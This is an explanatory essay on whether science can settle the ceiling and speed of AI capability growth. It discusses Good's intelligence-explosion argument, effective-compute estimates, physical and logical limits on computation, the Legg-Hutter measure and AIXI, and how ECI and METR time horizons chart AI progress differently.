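# Can science settle how far and how fast machine intelligence can grow?

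## The question, and what would count as settling it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, planning, proving theorems or designing software. Researchers have asked how capable these systems can become, and how soon, for about as long as the field has existed. They usually discuss the question using two reference points. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the bar for ASI roughly at reliably beating tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem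 with the technology of 2010. Some researchers expect progress to level off near AGI. Others expect it to continue steadily past AGI, or to accelerate, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors.

### Ceiling, speed and plateau

Arguments about how far AI will go often treat three questions as one. The first is how high the ceiling is, meaning the highest level of intelligence any machine could reach. This question has two versions, because a level that physics and logic allow may need more chips, electricity and money than anyone can obtain. The second is how fast machine intelligence will rise. The third is whether there will be a plateau on the way, a period in which capability stops rising or rises very slowly.

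Knowing the speed leaves the ceiling open. The equation for logistic growth shows why; Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it as the textbook case of fast growth that ends:

$$\dot{A} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

Here $A$ is capability, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it changes, $k$ sets the speed and $K$ is the ceiling. Dividing by $A$ gives a relative growth rate of $k(1 - A/K)$. When capability is a hundredth of the ceiling, this rate is 1% below that of a pure exponential. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the rate would be 0.1% below. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish these cases, so an observer could know $k$ quite well and almost nothing about $K$. Knowing $K$ wouldn't give the value of $k$ either. Ord makes the same point about faster-than-exponential growth, which could fit the true path very closely until capability came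 near its upper bound.

A plateau is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks, because growth also flattens when investors stop paying for larger machines, when training data run short, or when a government forbids the work. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the case for superintelligence, Chalmers (2010) groups disasters, disinclination and active prevention as "defeaters", which stop intelligent systems from using a capacity that they have. He also allows, without finding it very plausible, that human-like systems sit at a local maximum, where better systems are possible but no easy path leads to them. A ceiling, a defeater and a local maximum would all look the same on a chart of capability against time. So stagnation, however long, can't prove that machines have reached a ceiling, although a machine that performs at a given level does prove that the ceiling is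 at least that high.

Even if the best AI systems stopped improving, AI would keep getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

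The best-known case for a fast rise comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made it in a few sentences, which come apart into these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
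4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Once such a machine exists, it is by definition a better designer than any human, but the definition doesn't guarantee the repetition in step 4. Ord observes that Good left this repetition implicit, and it doesn't follow from machines being able to design machines. In an example from Chalmers, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs one better than itself, as Good supposed, but intelligence never passes about 1.21 times the starting level (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …). If the gain stayed at 10%, intelligence would pass a hundred times the starting level in 49 generations.

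In an awkward case in between, the gains run 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, each equal to 10% divided by the number of the generation. Growth then has no upper limit, but doubling the starting level takes more than 600 generations, so in practice it is a plateau.

So Good's argument also needs the premise that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. Chalmers calls his version the "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and says it could fail if intelligence has upper limits, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. But the premise need not hold forever or for every possible machine, since a hundred or so successful steps within one family of designs would be enough if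 each step were large enough.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges this premise, using the record of other sciences to argue that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Drug approvals in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chips kept up their regular doubling while the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold. Chips kept their pace because the industry kept adding labour and capital, and people who expect an explosion claim that AI systems would supply that growth in research labour themselves. The outcome then depends on which effect is larger, and no definition of intelligence can settle that, because it is a question about a number. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers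 an intelligence explosion?*, call this number $r$, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if $r$ is below 1, holds its pace at exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as $r$ stays above 1.

Good's argument also gives the order of events but not their timing, so a generation could take a week or thirty years. Chalmers therefore separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers speed up the machines that design the next computers. If processing speed doubles after two years of work by human-level machines, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules out infinite speed. Within physical limits, machines could still become much faster without becoming smarter, or become smarter slowly.

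### Bengio's position in 2022

In January 2022 the newspaper *La Presse* carried predictions that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and be a billion times smarter by mid-century. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, wrote a short reply, *Superintelligence*, that treats how far machine intelligence can grow and how fast as separate questions. He saw no reason to doubt that people can build machines at least as smart as themselves, because brains are complex machines and their existence shows that this level is possible. He was also confident about smarter machines, which could avoid some human biases and would have more data and memory. He was not confident about machines wildly more intelligent than humans, because many computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow, and nobody has yet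 found the limits of intelligence. He held that predictions of pace had no scientific basis, since research can stagnate for a long time, as it has on unifying the forces of physics, or leap after a breakthrough, as with deep learning.

These claims are not equally well supported. The argument from the brain is strong, and it puts the ceiling at human level or higher. The argument from exponential difficulty is weaker against superintelligence than it first appears, since the known results mostly concern the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation. It gives a reason to expect that some problems will be beyond any machine, but little reason to expect the ceiling to be near human level. Later work has challenged the claim about pace the most. Researchers now have several years of trend data on AI systems, and Chan and colleagues,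 including Bengio, find preliminary evidence that an intelligence explosion is possible. Whether such evidence provides a scientific basis for a date is still in dispute. Bengio's practical conclusion did not depend on a date. He wrote that governments should start regulating the technology at once because nobody knows how fast it will come.

### Effective compute

Most forecasts of pace start from compute, the amount of calculation available to build and run AI systems. Counting chips alone understates progress, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a task took three million operations last year and takes one million now, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

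Genewein and colleagues build their estimate of its growth from three yearly factors. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5 times. Spending on hardware rises about 2.5 times. Those two multiply to 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute that developers spend on their largest training runs (training is the process that fits a model to data). Algorithmic efficiency rises about 3 times. Hence

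$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

which they round down to about 10 times a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

The inputs matter more than the rounding. The same report cites a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 6 a year. Using 6 instead of 3 makes the product 22.5 and, over a decade, multiplies the result by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand.

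The multiplication is open to doubt because it treats efficiency as improving independently of hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that swapped individual innovations in and out of small language models to measure how much compute each one saved. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the innovations together produced a 7.9-fold gain. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over the older LSTM design grew from about eightfold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach. If the largest innovations produce their gains only at scale, part of the apparently steady flow of discoveries may be a by-product of growing budgets, and it would slow if spending slowed. Efficiency can also appear to grow exponentially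 when measured against one reference algorithm and not at all when measured against another.

Effective compute is an input, so even a perfect figure for it would not show how fast capability grows. Genewein and colleagues leave open how the two are related, and the tenfold figure is compatible with either linear or exponential progress. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential.

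### Three standards of "settled"

One way to settle a question is to prove the answer, which is then final as long as the premises hold. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no superintelligence that runs on a computer could decide this either. Proofs about growth are just as firm but less useful on their own. A theorist can prove that capability must accelerate if it obeys a certain equation, but nobody can prove that AI research obeys that equation.

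Measurement can answer some questions that proof leaves open, if the data are available. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran a model of automated AI research many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. In 49% of the runs, AI progress kept speeding up with no growth in chips or human researchers. Uncertainty about one input, the rate of efficiency progress, accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Measuring that rate better would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than measuring any other input. Outsiders can estimate it only indirectly, because the companies that build the leading systems hold the precise figures. And if ideas get harder to find, this year's rate may not hold after full automation.

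The remaining standard is that rival views must make different predictions, and someone must then check them. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his timing but doesn't affect his argument about what would follow once the machine existed. Believers and sceptics could therefore both keep their views. A better test comes from demography, in a case that Thorstad uses as a warning. A famous 1960 model fitted world population with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case 2026. Anyone who expected growth to level off had to disagree. Population growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

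A comparable test for AI is pending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an August 2025 survey by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Someone who expects an explosion within a few years should put the chance well above 20%, and someone who expects bottlenecks to limit growth should put it at 8% or lower.

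### From above and from below

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence. Theorists can bound it from above, mainly using AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that achieves the highest possible average score over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so every real machine falls short of it. Forecasters work from below by extrapolating from today's systems and trends, but superintelligence may be very different from anything in their data.

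The upper bound is proved, so it holds whatever engineers invent, but it gives no dates, and the best machine anyone could build may fall far short of the ideal agent. Extrapolating from measured trends does give dates and rates, but for AI those trends mostly cover about a decade and include only systems below the level in question.

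## What physics, mathematics and computer science say about the ceiling

AIXI is one of several upper bounds that hold for every machine anyone could build. The laws of physics limit how many operations a computer can perform and how many bits it can hold, and mathematicians have proved that no computer can do some tasks. Together these results imply that there is a ceiling, but how much we can learn from them about its height depends on how far each limit lies above present machines and brains.

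### Heat, speed, memory and distance

The physical limit closest to everyday hardware concerns heat. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy as heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why: the laws of motion never destroy information, so an erased bit has to go somewhere, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules it becomes heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is $2.87 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would pay for at most

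$$\frac{20}{2.87 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

bit erasures a second.

Estimates of what the brain computes are much lower. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He measured computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. He found $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s plausible, thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ is enough given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than $10^{21}$. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this.

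The Landauer figure is seven million times $10^{15}$, but it counts erasures rather than useful operations, so an ideal machine could not necessarily do the work of seven million brains on 20 watts. One floating-point operation consists of many simpler logic steps, several of which may each erase a bit, so the real gap could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because some steps erase nothing. The logic operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be recovered from its output. AND gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so it loses information and has to release heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only steps that, like NOT, lose no information. Landauer's bound therefore sets no limit on operations per joule for a machine that never erases information. Real computers make errors, though, and correcting errors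 means erasing bits, so Lloyd expects any practical computer to give off some heat.

Present chips are far from the bound. Carlsmith lists Nvidia's V100, a processor sold in 2020 that performed about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. It drew up to 300 watts, which at the bound is enough energy for a billion bit erasures per floating-point operation. Such an operation needs only thousands of logic steps. Newer chips do more computation per joule, but most of the gap remains.

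Quantum mechanics limits speed even for a machine that never erases anything. A system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to change into a distinguishable state ($\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant), so it can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a second. For one kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy, Lloyd calculates a maximum of $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. The older Bremermann's limit is about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second per kilogram. Critics found that its derivation misread the uncertainty principle, but the two figures differ only by a factor of four, and both are about 35 orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

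Real machines are unlikely to get near these limits. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd therefore also considers a less extreme case, in which every atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter stores one bit, and gets about $10^{40}$ operations a second. Heat would still be the obstacle, because if each of those operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off $3 \times 10^{19}$ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

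The Bekenstein bound limits memory in the same way. A sphere of radius $R$ containing energy $E$ can hold at most $2\pi RE/(\hbar c \ln 2)$ bits, where $c$ is the speed of light, and only a black hole reaches this limit. For something with the mass and size of a brain (1.4 kilograms, 7 centimetres), the limit is about $2.5 \times 10^{42}$ bits. By comparison, one neuroscientist whom Carlsmith cites put the connection strengths in his brain simulation at 10,000 terabytes, or about $10^{17}$ bits.

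The speed of light matters sooner, at least for very large machines. A signal takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth, and in that time a processor running at a billion cycles a second completes about 70 million cycles. A planet-sized computer would therefore have to work as many loosely connected parts. But nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second at most, so a signal takes at least a millisecond to cross a brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could be as tightly coordinated as a brain.

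A limit on the number of operations a machine can perform limits its intelligence only if there is also a limit to how much intelligence programmers can get out of each operation. An essay from the Foresight Institute argues that there is. Its example is a person who carries out a superintelligent program by hand, with cards and a pencil, perhaps a quadrillion times slower than a computer. If better programming could raise efficiency without limit, this person could eventually hold a brilliant conversation in real time without flipping the cards any faster. That is absurd, so efficiency must have a maximum. The argument seems right, and with a finite number of operations it implies a finite ceiling for any machine of finite mass and lifetime, but it doesn't indicate how high that ceiling is.

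### What logic rules out

Even with unlimited time and memory, a computer could not solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Then someone could write a second program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about that program, so H can't exist.

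Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems have a similar structure. They show that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Such axioms also can't prove their own consistency. Adding the missing statements as new axioms produces a new system with its own gaps. Genewein and colleagues note that this limits self-improvement in Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such a machine would have to pass up good changes whose benefit it can't prove. AI developers instead try a change and measure the result.

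Both theorems apply to every computer, and nothing suggests that human beings are exempt. Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, in which case the theorems would not apply to people, but most researchers assume that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process. If they are right, the theorems limit people and machines equally and don't show how large the gap in intelligence between them could be.

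Limits on practical computing look more serious. Many scheduling, routing and design problems are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Every known method for solving all cases exactly needs time that grows roughly exponentially with the size of the problem, although nobody has proved that no faster method exists. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most $10^{120}$ operations since the beginning. If the only way to solve a problem were to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, at one operation per combination, that would be enough for 398 choices. A million times as many operations would allow about 20 more.

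### Chess, and the trouble with worst cases

Chess shows why we can infer so little about skill from such figures. To play perfectly, a machine has to know whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss. Chess has more than $10^{44}$ legal positions, so a complete table with one bit per position would take more than $10^{19}$ kilograms of matter, about the mass of a large asteroid, even at Lloyd's density of one bit per nucleus. A cleverer method might need less, but Genewein and colleagues don't expect even a superintelligence to play provably perfect chess.

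Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and later programs are far stronger. They examine a tiny part of the tree of possible games and evaluate the rest by rules of thumb, many of them learned. Their moves may not be perfect, but they only have to be better than a human's. Similarly, approximate answers are often good enough for NP-hard problems in business and engineering. For a delivery company, a route 1% longer than the shortest possible one is good enough. A worst-case bound concerns methods that guarantee an exact answer to every instance, and people have never been able to guarantee that either.

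The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search problems in the 1990s, seem to be a more serious obstacle to machine intelligence. They show that every search method, including blind guessing, does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For example, there are eight sequences of three binary digits. Each possible pair of first digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so any rule for predicting the third digit from the first two is right for exactly four of the eight sequences.

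The theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all of those problems are patternless noise, in which experience is no help. The actual world is full of regularities, and a machine that exploits them can beat one that doesn't. So the theorems put no ceiling on ability in this world, but they do show that nobody can rank minds by general ability without first deciding which possible worlds count for more.

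### The Legg-Hutter formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to weight the worlds in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned that phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. It can describe a program or a person pressing buttons.
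- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The reward defines the goal, so winning at chess and finding food in a maze are different environments.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including random ones, with the condition that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
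- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed "reference machine".
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

The result, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. It scores lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. It is unclear where a human would rank, but Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much above some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

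The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test because the rule behind it is simpler, and the Legg-Hutter measure rewards the same preference.

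AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, each with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which makes hypotheses that predicted the observation badly less probable. It then weights every possible future by the updated probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because an experiment that is likely to lead to more reward later already has a high expected total reward.

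No agent can score higher on $\Upsilon$ than AIXI, because $\Upsilon$ is the reward an agent can expect in an environment drawn at random with those weights, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this expectation. The halting problem prevents any computer from running AIXI or calculating its score. To find the shortest program that produces a given output, a computer would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those keep running with no way to tell whether they will ever stop.

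Computers can approximate the ideal. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and set out to build a practical test from it. Programs that approximate AIXI itself also exist, and they are guaranteed to improve with more computation. But Genewein and colleagues report that in the brute-force versions, even linear gains in intelligence need very rapidly growing amounts of computation.

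Even AIXI isn't guaranteed to succeed in any particular world. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but this time that answer gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have survived. AIXI is perfect in the sense that it does best on average given its evidence, and it has to gather that evidence like any other agent.

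### Objections to the upper bound

The score depends on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language can be long in another, so changing the machine changes which environments count as simple. Any such machine can imitate any other by running a fixed interpreter program, so switching adds at most a constant number of bits to any description. Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight halves with each added bit, so a constant of 100 bits could change the weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, enough to reverse the ranking of two real agents. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, concede that the choice may matter in practice. They propose giving the learner a great deal of real data, because enough evidence outweighs any initial preference.

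A related complaint is that an average over all computable worlds measures the wrong thing, since people live in one world and care about a small part of it. One could restrict the average to tasks of human interest, but Genewein and colleagues argue that a hard restriction adds strong assumptions and gives up many of the optimality proofs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights, which favor simpler worlds. It supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Because of the no-free-lunch theorems, a critic who drops these weights has to propose others. Still, the preference for simplicity is an assumption about what the world is like, and the theorem about AIXI holds only relative to that assumption.

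AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. It therefore can't correctly represent itself as part of the world, or reason about another agent of the same kind. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory, by Meulemans and colleagues, that allows for both. AIXI's separation from its world matters for the ceiling because its infinite computation comes from outside that world, while a real machine has to find chips and power within its own.

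### Could the ceiling be close to the human level?

Since these bounds are so remote, people who expect a low ceiling need other arguments. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans are not the limit of intelligence. He reasons that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity are finite, so intelligence must be finite too, and its limit may be close. A finite limit is consistent with the physics above, but it doesn't follow that the limit is close, because a finite limit can be very far away.

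Biology gives the idea some support, at least for brains. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes the trade-offs that neurons face. Doubling the width of a nerve fibre doubles its energy use but speeds up signals by only about 40%. Fibres thinner than 150 to 200 nanometres become so noisy that they fire by accident, and many fibres in the human cortex are already close to that size. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, expects diminishing returns from improving brains further but doubts that there is a hard limit. So human intelligence may well be near the best that neurons can do inside a skull on 20 watts. A machine can use other materials, more power and more space. The same article notes that engineers can redesign a chip from scratch, while evolution has had to work with parts half a billion years old.

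On some tasks, the ceiling is at the human level. Legg and Hutter describe a game of guessing how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. Anyone who works this out plays as well as AIXI. If much of what matters in politics, markets or medicine were like this, with luck deciding whatever experts can't already predict, superhuman intelligence would bring smaller gains than one might expect. How much of life is like this is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies by field.

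Chaos produces a softer version of the same limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If it doubles every $T$ days, starts at $e$ and ruins the forecast once it reaches $d$, the forecast lasts for

$$T \log_2 \frac{d}{e}$$

days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then adds only ten doubling times. If errors doubled every two days, that would be 20 more days of forecast, and no amount of thought could replace the missing precision. This caps prediction, though, and a machine that can't predict a system far ahead may still be able to steer it by frequent small corrections.

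Kelly also attacks "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds up progress. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking, because the necessary data don't exist yet and experiments on living cells take time. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, eight of them in laboratories and trials. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut this to eight years. This is a serious objection to claims that superintelligence would cure everything in a week. However, it concerns how fast machine intelligence can grow more than how far, and it assumes that a better thinker would run the same experiments. Much of a good scientist's contribution is choosing experiments that make most of the others unnecessary.

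Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has a more specific proposal, the "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, which holds that systems trained mainly on human writing may be confined to human concepts. They recombine ideas such as force or cause extremely well, but people formed those ideas by dealing with the physical world, and a system that receives them ready-made may have no way to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as it is now, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity.

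That is plausible, but no single person in 1600 would have arrived there either. It took a whole society three centuries of instruments, mathematics and argument, so a fair test would give the machines instruments and time as well. Recent achievements don't decide the matter. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have found new algorithms, new mathematical constructions and a proof about the equations of fluid flow, which is more than most people expected from recombination. Yet a new proof can consist entirely of old concepts, and a defender of the barrier can say that these results do. If the problem is training on text, learning from sensors and experiments might remove the barrier, which would then be a plateau for one method. Lerchner's underlying argument is for a stronger claim, that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols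 to reality. That would be a ceiling for computers in general, but the argument rests on a disputed philosophical premise, and there is no proof of it comparable to those for the halting problem.

### Many machines at the human level

Genewein and colleagues reply that even if one of these arguments is correct and no single AI system ever gets much beyond a capable human, the ceiling for machines as a group could be far higher, because developers can copy software. They cite an estimate that the number of AI systems able to run at once may grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand copies would become more than 15 million in three years. The copies could share what they learn directly, and a single coordinator could in effect talk to all of them, which no human manager can do.

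Their bar for superintelligence is the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years. If we assume 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 expert-years. A million human-level copies running at ten times human speed would put in that much work in 11 days.

More hours of work do not always produce more results, however, because some problems have to be solved one step after another while extra workers wait. Similarity among the workers is a further weakness. Suppose each of 101 advisers is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they are copies that make the same errors. Human organisations benefit from the variety of their members, and it is an open question whether groups of near-identical AI systems can achieve something comparable. Copying also seems unlikely to overcome the strong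 form of the abstraction barrier. If one copy cannot form a new concept, a million copies probably cannot either, although they could still do a vast amount of work that needs no new concepts.

Even with these deductions, the argument makes a ceiling at the level of one human very unlikely. Research institutes and companies already do what no individual can, even though they are made up of people, who are slow to train and impossible to copy. A ceiling just above what the best human organisations achieve is harder to exclude.

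### How much room is left

The lower end of the range is based on the brain, as Bengio's argument was. A machine that matched the brain's energy efficiency could run the equivalent of 50 million brains on a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, so a very large collective would require better engineering but no exotic physics.

At the upper end, Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter is 25 powers of ten above Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. If every equal step in ability requires twice as much computation as the one before, that difference allows 83 steps. If every step requires a thousand times as much, it allows eight. No theorem establishes how quickly the requirement grows. The proofs are therefore compatible with a ceiling modestly above the best human organisations and with one so high that comparison with humans stops being useful. The ceiling will also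 differ between tasks, from guessing fair coin flips to designing molecules.

A proof that narrowed this range would have to identify useful tasks for which even a rough answer is infeasible to compute. Codebreaking is probably one, since an almost correct key does not decrypt the message, but theorists know of few results showing this for the tasks people most want done. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation that takes little computation can be is to find one and run it.

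## Measuring intelligence above the human level

Running a machine on a hard problem is informative only if someone can score the result. Researchers can rank two systems fairly easily by giving them the same tasks and seeing which does better. But a claim that AI is accelerating or levelling off compares this year's gain with last year's, so it needs a scale on which equal distances stand for equal gains, as degrees do for temperature. Researchers have no agreed scale of this kind for intelligence. The measures they use instead give different results for the same progress, and many run out of hard questions as machines catch up with the people who wrote them.

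### The same progress in points and in hours

Charts of AI progress mostly use one of two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR estimates time horizons, mainly from software tasks.

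The table compares three models released within three months of each other. The ECI scores, with 90% ranges, come from Epoch AI. The horizons, with 95% ranges, come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data file.

| Model | ECI | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
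| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between the first model and the last, the ECI rose by 5 points and the 50% horizon multiplied by about 2.4. Epoch AI noticed a similar relationship when it launched the index, with 5 points roughly matching one doubling of METR's horizon. The best ECI score has lately risen by about 14 points a year. At 5 points per doubling, that is 2.8 doublings a year, which makes the horizon about seven times longer. This progress is a straight line when plotted in points but a steepening curve when plotted in hours.

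Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons to put progress on a roughly linear scale. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, fits that logarithm as a straight-line function of the ECI.

Ord finds the same ambiguity in chess. Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against each other, are the logarithm of a more basic quantity called strength. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, and a gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points every year, its Elo rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 a year.

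The size of an advance depends on the unit used to measure it. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6's was 7.1 hours longer. Measured in hours, that one product update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to November 2025. Measured in ECI points, it was an ordinary step, about as large as the one from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Pro between April and September 2024. The ECI description is easier to believe, even though hours may look like the more natural unit because an hour is a real quantity with a real zero. But this preference for ECI is an intuition about the word "better", and no experiment has tested it.

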